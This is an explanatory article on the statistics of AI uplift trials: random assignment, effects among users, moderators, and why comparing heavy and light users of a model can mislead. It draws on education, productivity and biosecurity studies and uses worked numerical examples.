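# Using Participants' Interaction Data to Explain Who Gains From AI Assistance

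## Uplift trials and what they record about participants

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group that may use the model (the AI arm) or a group that may not (the control arm), give both groups the same tasks, and compare the results. Uplift is the improvement that access causes. Most of these trials involve large language models, the text-based systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

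The term "uplift trial" is slightly misleading, because access to AI does not always help. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call it a misnomer for this reason in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, which draws on interviews with 16 researchers who run such trials. Access can even do harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomized access to an AI tutor in university courses with 2,379 undergraduates. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations relative to other sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimated fall was 0.29 standard deviations, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

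AI developers and governments use uplift trials to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon. For some years they could rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that the model answers alone. A model that scored below the experts gave some reassurance. That reassurance has largely gone. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay published by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. But a high score does not show whether a novice using the same model could carry out the laboratory work. A trial tests both the model's capability and the participants' ability to use it.

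Economists, employers and educators run the same kind of experiment to find out whether AI makes people more productive or helps them learn. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial with 573 consultants and gave the AI arm ChatGPT and training for data science tasks outside the consultants' skills. The AI arm scored higher on all three tasks but was no better afterwards at answering technical questions without ChatGPT.

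The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials on weapons-related risks, including a laboratory study with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift and a computer-based study in which 57 novices became about four times as accurate. In trials this small, researchers can often estimate the average effect only roughly, and they have little data for explaining differences between participants.

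### What random assignment measures

Early adopters of AI tend to be more skilled or more motivated than people who don't use it, so a simple comparison of the two groups would credit the model with advantages that its users already had. Random assignment in a large enough trial makes the two arms alike, on average, in skill, motivation and everything else, including traits that nobody measured. Any difference in average outcome beyond what chance would produce then comes from the assignment.

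The standard comparison groups participants by the arm they were randomly assigned to, regardless of whether or how they used the model. Statisticians call the result the intention-to-treat effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site that assigned 77 novices to an arm with language models and the internet, and 76 to an arm with the internet alone. Two people in the AI arm left within 48 hours without ever opening the models. The main analysis still counts them in that arm, because dropping them would mean the two groups were no longer formed by chance alone.

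The measured effect is always relative to what the control arm has. In the Active Site trial, it was the value of language models on top of ordinary web access, which is smaller than their value to someone with no help at all. The measured effect also includes any effect of knowing that one has an AI model, since researchers can hardly blind participants to whether they have one.

An average doesn't show how much each person gained or lost. Suppose that four people take a test marked out of 100, and that we could somehow see each person's score both without the model and with it. The table gives three invented sets of scores with the model, and shows each person's gain or loss in brackets.

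| Person | Without the model | With it: equal gains | With it: one large gain | With it: gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 50 (+10) | 80 (+40) | 80 (+40) |
| Ben | 50 | 60 (+10) | 50 (0) | 70 (+20) |
| Carla | 60 | 70 (+10) | 60 (0) | 60 (0) |
| Dev | 70 | 80 (+10) | 70 (0) | 50 (−20) |
| Average | 55 | 65 (+10) | 65 (+10) | 65 (+10) |

The average gain is 10 points in each case. But a biosecurity assessor could find one person in four gaining 40 points far more alarming than everyone gaining 10, and a teacher would want to know about Dev.

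No trial produces a table of each person's gain from the model. That gain is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the score a person would get with the model and Y(0) is the score the same person would get without it. Researchers observe only Y(1) for people in the AI arm and only Y(0) for people in the control arm, so one of the two scores is missing for every person. Because randomization makes the two groups similar, the difference between their average scores estimates the average gain.

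A bigger trial would not reveal which column is true, because all three contain the same scores with the model, 50, 60, 70 and 80, in different orders. Suppose researchers enrolled thousands of people like Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev and split them at random. Whichever column was true, the scores in the control arm would be 40, 50, 60 and 70 in equal numbers, and those in the AI arm would be 50, 60, 70 and 80 in equal numbers. These results would fit both everyone gaining 10 points and a quarter of the participants losing 20. A high scorer in the AI arm therefore did not necessarily gain from the model. If gains were equal, the person with 80 would be Dev, who would have done well without it.

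Having each person work both with and without the model helps somewhat, but each condition needs a different task because people can attempt a task for the first time only once. Researchers must then assume that practice on one task does not affect performance on the other, and either assume that the tasks are equally hard or average over many of them.

### Moderators, mediators and post-randomization variables

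Researchers can learn more if they know something about the participants beforehand. Suppose everyone in the invented trial had taken a pretest that identified the people like Ana. Comparing the two arms among those people would show an average gain of 10 points in the first case and 40 in the other two. Repeating the comparison among people like Dev would distinguish the remaining two cases. Prior skill is a moderator here, meaning a characteristic fixed before randomization by which the effect of access may differ. Whether a student's parents went to university is also fixed before randomization, and in the university trial Liu and colleagues estimated greater academic losses among first-generation students.

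This approach estimates average effects for groups, not any one person's gain, and it needs many participants. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing the effect itself. The paper lists familiarity with AI and expertise in the subject as the strongest expected moderators and recommends measuring both before assignment. It is hard to make up for missing these measurements later, because eight weeks of using a chatbot may change how familiar a participant is with chatbots.

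A mediator is something that access changes and that in turn changes the outcome. For example, a novice with access to a model might ask it for step-by-step instructions for growing cells and keep the cells alive by following them. The request would then be one of the ways access produced the gain.

To show that a variable is a mediator, researchers have to establish that access changed the variable and that the variable changed the outcome. Random assignment establishes only the first. Liu and colleagues could therefore conclude that access to the tutor reduced students' participation on the course's online platform by 0.90 standard deviations, but not that lower participation caused the lower grades. The tutor might have lowered grades in some other way and reduced participation as a side effect.

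Platform participation is a post-randomization variable, meaning one measured after assignment that assignment may have affected. So is every record of how people used a model. Access was assigned at random, but participants chose how many questions to ask, and their skill, their interest and how badly the work was going all influenced that choice.

### What trials record

Trials collect usage data partly to check that the experiment went as planned, with the AI arm using the model and the control arm avoiding it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot trial, argues that observations of how participants use an AI system should count as much as the quantitative results. The Active Site trial collected data from several sources. Monitoring software and a browser extension tracked applications and time on websites, a database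 held attendance and survey answers, and participants kept their laboratory notebooks in shared online folders.

The simplest measure is the number of prompts, the messages that a participant sends to the model. Hong and colleagues used a script to count them in the chat logs. The count can mislead because messages differ in size and purpose. If one participant pastes in a protocol, describes what went wrong and asks four questions in a single prompt, and another sends the same material in ten short prompts, the second appears to have used the model ten times as much. A high count can also mean that a participant kept asking because the earlier answers were useless.

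Counting tokens, the short chunks of text that language models read and write, accounts for length. But the total can include the model's replies, so a wordy model raises it without any extra effort from the participant. Neither measure distinguishes between models, either. Participants in the Active Site trial received two new models in August 2025, before the eight weeks were over, and a prompt to a newer model may have produced better advice than the same prompt in June.

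Time with the model looks more like a measure of effort. Software can record how long a chat window was open or in the foreground, and better systems use mouse and keyboard activity to separate active from idle time. Counting all the time a window is open includes minutes when nobody is reading it. Strict idle detection misses time a participant spends reading an answer carefully or following it at the laboratory bench.

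Uploads of photographs and files show whether people used a model's ability to examine an image, such as a photograph of a failed cell culture. Upload counts depend on what each company's export contains. Claude's exported data did not include files, so the Active Site count of image uploads covers only the OpenAI and Google models, and someone who sent every photograph to Claude would appear to have sent none. Web searches show what participants looked up elsewhere, but they are harder to interpret now that search engines show AI-written summaries above the results. Unless researchers block those summaries, as the Active Site team did, participants in the control arm can end up using AI when they search.

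Transcripts preserve both sides of the conversation, so researchers can use them to judge whether the advice was good, which they can't do from counts. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the Active Site transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. A transcript does not show whether the participant read the answer, understood it or acted on it. Screen recordings show some of this, because they capture participants pasting, editing and switching to other websites, but they don't capture the reasoning behind those actions. Some researchers therefore ask participants to think aloud as they work.

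Analyzing all of this takes a lot of labor. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), a qualitative study, produced 139 prompts and 22 hours of audio and screen recordings from just 16 sessions. Someone has to watch those recordings, although a script can count the prompts in a moment.

Programming tools offer another measure, because they can record which code suggestions the user accepts. This log doesn't show what the user does afterwards. A programmer may accept ten lines and delete nine of them, or reject a suggestion and then type out the same idea by hand. Researchers also have to judge independently whether the suggestion was right. Notebooks and surveys supply the participant's own account, but participants write down only what they think is worth noting, and their survey answers depend on memory and self-image. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled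 Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people may underreport their use of AI for fear of seeming dependent on it.

Study logs don't record what participants do outside the study's platform. Participants in either arm can use a different chatbot on their phones at home. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with drug trials, where the control group probably couldn't get the drug. Researchers respond by blocking websites, having participants work in supervised rooms and, in some trials, offering an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. In the Active Site trial's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm reported occasional use of AI tools, but this figure depends on participants having answered honestly.

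Low usage can also reflect the study's setup more than the participant. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI, notes that participants often use the model less than researchers expect, and advises evaluators to look for friction in the study environment. For example, participants wearing laboratory gloves will ask fewer questions if they have to walk back to a laptop to type them.

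Researchers use these imperfect records to study two questions. The first is how the participants who gained differ from those who did not. No individual's gain can be observed directly, so researchers have to compare groups or make assumptions about how each person would have done without the model. The second is whether changing how people use the model would change how much they gain. Logs alone cannot answer this, because participants chose their own way of working, but an experiment can assign people to different ways of using the model. In one school trial planned for 2027 and described in the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*, researchers will compare science revision with an AI tool in its standard mode, with the tool in a guided mode, and without AI. The pupils will take a test without help one to two weeks later.

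## Why comparing heavy and light users can mislead

The quickest way to look for the participants who gained is to split the AI arm by usage. Researchers compare how well heavy users, who sent many prompts, and light users, who sent few, did on the task. If the heavy users did better, researchers may naturally conclude that asking more helps.

Random assignment determines who has access to the AI, but not who uses it or how much, and use varies a great deal among participants. Stanford SCALE's *Study: Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn’t Mean They’ll Use Them* describes two randomized trials of an AI reading tutor with about 350 elementary school students, who were supposed to log on for at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Of the students assigned to work with the tutor on their own, just over 60% in one school district and 53% in the other ever logged on.

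Economists call a variable endogenous when the things that determine it also affect the outcome. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025), the registered plan for a trial at Middlebury College, cites the endogeneity of AI usage in observational data as a reason to run an experiment. One group of students is allowed to use AI while learning about an unfamiliar topic and the other is not, so the comparison between the two groups is sound. But Contractor and Reyes also plan to classify the prompts that students in the AI group send and correlate the types of prompt with test scores, to find which ways of using AI most help learning. This second comparison is observational, even though it takes place inside an experiment, and usage is just as endogenous in it. Students who ask for explanations instead of finished drafts may be the ones who care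 about the topic and would have remembered more of it anyway.

### How heavy and light users come to differ

Differences in skill can distort the comparison in either direction. Skilled participants may use the model more because they know what to ask and can follow the answers. Heavy use then looks more helpful than it is, because these participants would have done well without the model. Or they may use it less because they already know how to do the work, which makes heavy use look less helpful than it is, or even harmful.

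Motivation mostly makes heavy use look more helpful than it is. A participant who badly wants to succeed will probably send more prompts, but will also watch more videos, take better notes and repeat a failed procedure more often. A researcher who looks only at the prompt count will credit the model with the results of that other effort.

Being stuck has the opposite effect. People ask for help when something is going wrong, so difficulty causes both use and failure. Statisticians call this reverse causation, because a researcher who blames heavy use for poor results has the order of events backwards. The problem arose before chatbots, in research on computer tutors. *Does Help Help?*, by Chang, Beck and colleagues, pointed out that students often ask a tutor about words they do not know, so comparing words with and without help requests would make the help look bad. A later paper, also called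 *Does help help?* (Beck, Chang and colleagues, 2008), tried different ways of analyzing a tutor's help and got divergent results.

Sometimes the software requires more use from people who make more mistakes. *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026) is the plan for a trial of an AI math tutor in middle schools. After some mistakes, students in the AI group must go through the solution with the tutor before they can continue. A student who makes many mistakes therefore builds up many interactions without choosing to ask for anything. The researchers will report how usage relates to learning in the AI group, but will label the associations descriptive, not causal.

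Finishing early, like being stuck, makes heavy use look worse. Someone whose cells survive on the first attempt has nothing more to ask about them, and ends the trial with a low prompt count and a success. Giving up early makes heavy use look better, because it leaves a low count and a failure. Dividing the count by the number of sessions attended accounts for people who leave, but not for people who solve the problem in the second week, stop asking about it and keep coming to the laboratory.

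Participants' choice of tasks can also distort the comparison. In the Active Site trial, they could decide which of the available laboratory tasks to attempt at any time, which Hong and colleagues list as one of the design features that limit causal conclusions about individual tasks. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled with molecular cloning, the assembly of DNA fragments, for which the models often gave them incorrect sequences. Someone who spent weeks on cloning could have sent hundreds of prompts and completed very little because of the task. Heavy use looks less helpful than it is if participants take their hardest problems to the model. It can also look helpful when extra prompts add nothing on any given task, if participants mostly use the model for tasks it handles well.

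Several of these influences are usually present at once, and a prompt count gives no indication of which is the strongest.

### An example with 100 people

Suppose the AI arm of a trial has 50 skilled and 50 unskilled people. Without AI, 60% of the skilled and 20% of the unskilled would succeed at the task. Access to the model raises everyone's chance of success by 10 percentage points, however much they use it, so 70% of the skilled and 30% of the unskilled succeed. Suppose also that the unskilled use the model more because they need more help, so 80% of them are heavy users, compared with 20% of the skilled.

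| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 7 of 10 succeed (70%) | 28 of 40 succeed (70%) |
| Unskilled | 12 of 40 succeed (30%) | 3 of 10 succeed (30%) |
| Everyone | 19 of 50 succeed (38%) | 31 of 50 succeed (62%) |

Heavy users succeed 38% of the time and light users 62%. The whole gap arises because 40 of the 50 heavy users are unskilled, compared with 10 of the 50 light users. A researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude that heavy use cuts a person's chance of success by 24 points, and might advise people to use the model less, but using it less would not improve their success.

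Reversing the shares reverses the conclusion. Suppose 80% of the skilled and 20% of the unskilled are heavy users, perhaps because the skilled find the model easier to work with. Heavy users then succeed 62% of the time and light users 38%, so heavy use appears to add 24 points. In both versions, asking more actually has no effect, and access adds 10 points.

Comparing each group with the whole control arm is also misleading. With the same mix of people, 40% of the control arm would succeed, so the heavy users in the table would seem to have lost 2 points by having the model and the light users to have gained 22. The right comparison is with how each group would have done without AI. The heavy users, 10 skilled and 40 unskilled people, would have had 14 successes out of 50, or 28%, which is 10 points below their actual result. The light users would have managed 52%, also 10 points below their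 actual result. But the researchers cannot pick out the people in the control arm who would have become heavy or light users, because nobody there has the model.

### Controlling for skill

The difference between heavy and light users disappears when researchers compare people of equal skill, as the top two rows of the table show. Heavy and light users both succeed 70% of the time among skilled people and 30% of the time among unskilled people. Controlling for skill in a regression, a statistical model that relates the outcome to several variables at once, does much the same thing.

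This works here because skill is the only thing that affects both use and success, and because the researchers know exactly who is skilled. If they had not measured skill, they would have only the bottom row, with its 24-point gap. A rough measure of skill would only partly solve the problem. Suppose a pretest correctly classifies 80% of the skilled people and 80% of the unskilled people, and its mistakes are unrelated to how much people later use the model. The group labeled skilled then contains 40 skilled and 10 unskilled people. In that group, 50% of heavy users succeed, compared with 68% of light users. In the group labeled unskilled, 32% of heavy users and 50% of light users succeed. Comparing people within these groups reduces the false gap from 24 points to about 18.

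In real trials, steady hands, patience and the habit of checking answers could all affect both how much participants use the AI and how well they do, and researchers seldom measure all of these traits. Measuring more of them before the trial has its own risk. In *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out that questions asked beforehand may prime participants to react differently to the treatment. A pretest also cannot record what happens during the trial, such as a participant sending forty prompts because their cells died in the third week.

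Researchers could try to fill that gap with something they measured during the trial, such as the number of failed attempts in the first week. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment*, concluded that no single approach to this kind of adjustment is right for every observational study. Adjusting only for characteristics that people had before the treatment can give a biased answer, and so can adjusting for later variables as well, for different reasons. He thought that adjusting for a later variable may be advisable when it is a plausible substitute for an important earlier one that nobody recorded, as when test scores from the second year of high school replace scores from before high school. It may also be advisable when the groups differ a lot on a later variable that the treatment was not expected to change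 much. In both cases, he wrote, researchers will typically need to check how much their conclusions depend on assumptions about the treatment's effect on that variable.

Early failures could be such a substitute for skill. But if good advice in the first few days prevented some failures, people who asked a lot would have failed less because they asked. Adjusting for early failures would then remove part of the benefit the researchers were trying to measure.

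### Selecting people by what happened after assignment

Comparisons between the AI arm and the control arm have the same problem when researchers condition on a post-randomization variable, for example by dropping participants who hardly used the model, splitting both arms by time spent on the task, or controlling for web searches in a regression. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found such practices in 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. They show that the resulting error can have any size and either direction.

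One of their own experiments shows how misleading this can be. They gave about 1,200 people a short biography of a Colorado Supreme Court judge and asked how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. A randomly chosen group read a version mentioning that Donald Trump had named her as a possible U.S. Supreme Court nominee, which lowered support for her by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then split the participants by how close they felt to the judge's politics, which they had asked about after the biography. The endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among people who felt close to her and lower it by 0.46 among the rest.

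Neither figure measures the effect of the endorsement on a fixed group of people, because reading about Trump changed who felt close to the judge. It made participants see her as more conservative, so those who felt close to her in the endorsement group were more conservative than those who did in the other group. The researchers undid the randomization when they split the sample by how close participants said they felt after the reading. Checking that equal numbers in each group felt close to her would not have been enough, since they could still have been different kinds of people.

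In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI access on cell culture differed with the number of YouTube searches participants made, and found no sign of this. But participants made those searches during the trial, and the AI arm searched the internet less than the control arm. Someone who made twenty searches in one arm may therefore differ from someone who made twenty in the other, so we can learn little from the result about whether people who like learning from videos gain more or less from AI.

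Selection also occurs when researchers analyze only the people who reached a later step. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which researchers emailed election officials under Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of those with non-Latino white names. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were, which excluded officials who had not replied. If some officials replied only to non-Latino white names, and did so curtly, their replies would be included for that group but have no counterpart among the replies to Latino names.

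Laboratory trials have many such steps. Participants in the Active Site trial had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and 53 people in the AI arm and 42 in the control arm did so. Comparing virus production only among these people would be risky, because access may have helped some weaker participants through the first step. In the invented trial, 35 skilled and 15 unskilled people pass the first task with the model, while 30 skilled and 10 unskilled people pass in a control arm of the same size and mix. Suppose the model is useless on a second task, so that 60% of the skilled and 20% of the unskilled succeed in either arm. Among those who reach it, 48% of the AI arm and 50% of the control arm succeed, and the model appears slightly harmful. If access had helped only the unskilled with the first task, raising their success from 20% to 60%, the model would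 have helped more people pass that task but would look worse on the second, with success rates of 40% and 50%, because more of the people who reached it in the AI arm would be unskilled.

Restricting an analysis to people who stayed to the end introduces the same kind of selection. When Hong and colleagues counted all 153 participants, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the AI arm's favor about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the conventional 5% limit for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). Exactly 64 people remained in each arm, so the arms lost similar numbers of people, but the kinds of people they lost may have differed. The second comparison exaggerates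 the benefit if bad advice drove struggling participants out of the AI arm while similar people in the control arm carried on, and understates it if having a model to talk to kept struggling participants going. The researchers treated this analysis only as supporting evidence.

The math tutor trial involves the same choice. Its researchers want to know how students recover from a first mistake. That analysis leaves out students who never make a mistake, and access to the tutor may affect which students make one. *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* classes these analyses as exploratory for that reason.

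### Noisy measures of use

Prompt counts, token totals and window times only roughly measure how much each person used the model. Random error in these measures makes the association between use and success look weaker than it is.

Suppose that the recorded count equals a person's true use plus an error, and that the error is unrelated to true use and to success. The reliability of the count is the share of its variation between people that comes from true use:

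reliability = variance of true use ÷ (variance of true use + variance of error)

If success rises in a straight line with true use, the estimated slope is, on average, the true slope multiplied by the reliability of the counts. Statisticians call this attenuation. It happens because measurement error adds variation to the counts without making high counts go with success, so the same difference in success is spread over a wider range of counts.

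For example, suppose the number of questions people actually ask per week has a standard deviation of 10, and so does the error in the prompt count. Both variances are 100, so the reliability is 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5. If people who ask ten more questions have a success rate 8 points higher on average, people with ten more recorded prompts will have a rate only 4 points higher. The correlation shrinks by the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of 0.30 becomes about 0.21. Researchers need about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 at the usual 5% level. For a correlation of 0.21, they need about 170, more than twice the number in the Active Site trial's AI arm.

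Controlling for skill fixed the problem in the 100-person example, but it makes attenuation worse. It removes the part of true use that skill predicts and leaves all of the measurement error. If R² is the share of the variation in recorded prompts that the pretest predicts, the reliability of the remaining variation is (reliability − R²) ÷ (1 − R²). With a reliability of 0.5 and an R² of 0.2, reliability falls to 0.375. Researchers who add more controls to remove confounding may therefore see the association shrink even when more use helps.

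The formula also assumes that the error is random, which it often isn't. If skilled participants tend to pack several questions into one prompt, the count understates their use more than other people's. They end up among the light users, which makes heavy use look worse than it is. This kind of error can even change the sign of the result, rather than just pulling it toward zero.

A finding of no association between use and success, such as the one Hong and colleagues reported for tokens and cell culture, is therefore weak evidence that use makes no difference. Attenuation may have hidden a modest benefit in a small sample. The relationship may also be curved, with people who ask almost nothing and people who ask constantly both doing worse than those in between. A straight line can miss such a pattern entirely. Or a real benefit may have been canceled out because the heaviest users were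 less likely to succeed to begin with. In the 100-person example, suppose that heavy use added a further 24 points to a person's chance of success. Then 94% of the skilled heavy users and 54% of the unskilled heavy users would succeed, which makes 31 out of 50, or 62%, the same rate as among the light users. *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable*, a textbook chapter by Gelman and Hill, describes both this case and the opposite one, in which self-selection produces a difference without any effect.

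More precise logs would reduce the attenuation but not the canceling, because people would still choose how much to ask. Some researchers have started to randomize the conditions that influence that choice. Abel (2026), in *Conditions of AI Engagement in Learning*, plans to do this with about 1,600 participants, who can consult a menu of AI-generated hints as much or as little as they like. Another 400 will have no hints.

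## Statistical methods for linking use to gains

The right method depends on the claim researchers want to make. A large enough trial that randomizes only access can show whether skilled people gain more than unskilled people. To show that asking for step-by-step instructions makes people succeed, researchers would need strong further assumptions.

The invented trial is a good test of these methods because we know its true effects. Each arm has 50 skilled and 50 unskilled people. Access raises the success rate from 60% to 70% among the skilled and from 20% to 30% among the unskilled, and heavier use does not raise it further.

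### Testing whether one group gains more

To find out whether skill moderates the effect of access, researchers estimate the effect in each group and subtract:

interaction = (skilled with AI − skilled without) − (unskilled with AI − unskilled without)

In the invented trial, the difference in gain between skill levels is (70 − 60) − (30 − 20) = 0, so the gain doesn't depend on skill. Statisticians call this difference an interaction and usually estimate it with a regression that includes access, skill and their product.

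*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomized trials, says that researchers comparing two groups should use an interaction test, which tests whether the effects in the groups differ from each other. In one survey it cites, 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, but only 42% of those used an interaction test. A common mistake is to test each group separately and conclude that the model helps only the skilled because only their result is statistically significant. For example, a trial with 640 people might find a gain of 12.5 points among the skilled and 7.5 among the unskilled. If each estimate has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 5 points, only the first gain is significant. But the difference between the gains is only 5 points, with a standard error of about 7, so chance could easily produce it.

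Interactions need large samples because they compare smaller groups. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives the derivation for N people split evenly between the arms and between two kinds of people. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcome within each group, then:

standard error of the average effect = 2σ ÷ √N

standard error of the interaction = 4σ ÷ √N

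The average effect compares two groups of N/2 people, while the interaction compares differences among four groups of N/4. The chance errors of all four groups add up, so the interaction's standard error is twice as large. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, researchers need four times as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, they must halve the standard error again to detect it as reliably, which takes 16 times the original sample.

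In the invented trial, σ is about 45 points, so researchers would need about 640 people for an 80% chance of detecting the average gain of 10 points. The number they would need to detect the interaction depends on how much the gain differs between the two groups.

| Gain among the skilled | Gain among the unskilled | Interaction | People needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 5 points | about 10,000 |
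| 15 points | 5 points | 10 points | about 2,600 |
| 20 points | 0 points | 20 points | about 640 |

The fourfold figure in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore corresponds to the middle row. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* notes that interactions are often modest and that their expected size depends on their shape, so researchers have to specify the pattern they expect before calculating a sample size. In a trial with 153 participants, like Active Site's, the gains of two equally large groups would have to differ by about 40 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

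Small trials also exaggerate the interactions they find. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size, and the estimates that reach significance average more than three times the true size. With 640 people and a true interaction of 5 points, the significant estimates would average about 17 points. Researchers who test a dozen moderators and report only the significant one are likely to publish a similarly exaggerated estimate, which is one reason *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks them to say which analyses they planned in advance.

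Even a large, planned test has two limits. First, the result can depend on the scale used to measure gains. Suppose the AI raises the success rate of skilled participants from 60% to 70% and that of unskilled participants from 20% to 30%. Both groups gain 10 points, but the odds of success are multiplied by 1.56 for the skilled and 1.71 for the unskilled. A logistic regression, which works with odds, would therefore suggest that the AI helped the unskilled more. Second, researchers randomize access to the AI, not skill. If skilled people gain more, the reason may be something that goes along with skill, such as fluent English, and teaching the others the skill might not raise their gain.

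### The effect among people who use the model

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 people in the AI arm never open the model, and that success still rises from 40% to 50%. If those 20 gained nothing, the other 80 account for all ten extra successes:

effect among users = intention-to-treat effect ÷ share who use the model = 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 points

Economists call this the complier effect, because it applies to people who use the model if they have access and not otherwise. If 5% of the control arm also used the model, researchers would divide by the difference in use between the arms, 0.75, and get 13.3 points.

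Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, sets out four assumptions behind this calculation. Access must be as good as random, which the experiment ensures. Access must lead some people to use the model. Nobody may use the model only when denied access, which is impossible if the control arm cannot get it. The fourth assumption, which Imbens describes as typically the most controversial, is the exclusion restriction: access may affect the outcome only through use. If Y(z, x) is a person's outcome with assignment z and use x, then

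Y(1, x) = Y(0, x) for every x

Imbens gives an example of how this can fail. In one experiment, researchers sent letters to randomly chosen doctors, encouraging them to vaccinate their patients against flu. A doctor who got the letter might also have taken other steps to protect patients, and the calculation would then include the effects of those steps in the estimated effect of the vaccine.

In AI trials, assignment to an arm can also affect scores in ways other than through use of the model. The AI arm may get a training session that teaches something about the task, or people in the control arm may become discouraged when they learn they have no model. If the training session alone adds 2 points for everyone in the AI arm, use of the model accounts for only 8 of the 10 points, and the true effect among users is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 points instead of 12.5. In a panel discussion published in *University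 of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, the statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen said that researchers can identify complier effects under reasonable assumptions when the control arm cannot get the treatment. But he was speaking of double-blind trials, and people in an AI trial know which arm they are in.

Low uptake magnifies any violation, because researchers divide by a smaller number. The doctors' letters raised vaccination by only 11.9 percentage points, so any direct effect of the letters would be multiplied by more than eight. When uptake is high, the calculation hardly changes the result. In the Active Site trial, two of the 77 people in the AI arm never opened the models. If everyone else did, the difference of 13.5 points in cell culture becomes 13.9, but this adjustment doesn't explain why only some users succeeded.

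### Why random access does not give a dose-response curve

Researchers could instead divide the gain by the average number of prompts. If people in the AI arm gained 10 points and sent 50 prompts on average, the estimate would be 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2 points per prompt. Economists call this the average causal response. It is a weighted average of the effects of the first prompt, the second and so on, with more weight on the prompts that more people reach. But if everybody sent at least five prompts, the estimate would be the same whether every prompt helped a little or the first five produced the whole gain. Rose and Shem-Tov (2021), in *On Recoding Ordered Treatments as Binary Indicators*, warn that the average can differ in sign from the effects researchers care about.

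They also show how much researchers can learn when nobody in the control arm has the treatment. The trial then measures how well each dose group does with the treatment, but only the overall average without it. In the invented trial, heavy users succeed 38% of the time, light users 62%, and the control arm 40%. The two groups of users are equally large, so their success rates without the model must average 40%, but the heavy users' rate without it could be anything from 0% to 80%. Their gain could therefore be anywhere from −42 to +38 points, and the light users' gain anywhere from −18 to +62. If researchers assume that access harmed neither group on average, both ranges shrink to between 0 and 20 points, and the true gain is 10 points in each group.

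Knowing both gains exactly would still not give a dose-response curve, because the two groups contain different people. Rose and Shem-Tov applied their method to an Oregon experiment that randomized low-income people's access to Medicaid, the public health insurance program. The participants who stayed on Medicaid longest because of the experiment used the most health care and reported the worst health.

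Cutting the dose at a threshold makes the estimate worse. If researchers count only heavy use as treatment, they divide 10 points by the 50% of people who were heavy users and get 20 points, twice the true gain, because the calculation attributes light users' gains to heavy users. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) explains this as a failure of the exclusion restriction. Access can change the outcome of someone who uses the model but stays below the threshold, even though the analysis records that person as untreated.

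### Mediation analysis and the kind of use

Mediation analysis splits the effect of access into a part that works through some intermediate step and a part that does not. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, define the parts with a mediator M, which takes the value M(1) if a person has access and M(0) if the person does not:

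mediated effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. The difficult term is Y(1, M(0)), the outcome a person would have with access if the mediator kept the value it would have had without access. In general, nobody can observe this outcome.

If the mediator is simply use of the model, mediation analysis gives a nearly trivial answer. A person without access sends no prompts, so M(0) is zero, and Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for someone who has access but never uses the model. Under the exclusion restriction, this equals the outcome without access. The direct effect is therefore zero, and use mediates 100% of the gain in this trial and in any other where a model helps people only when they use it.

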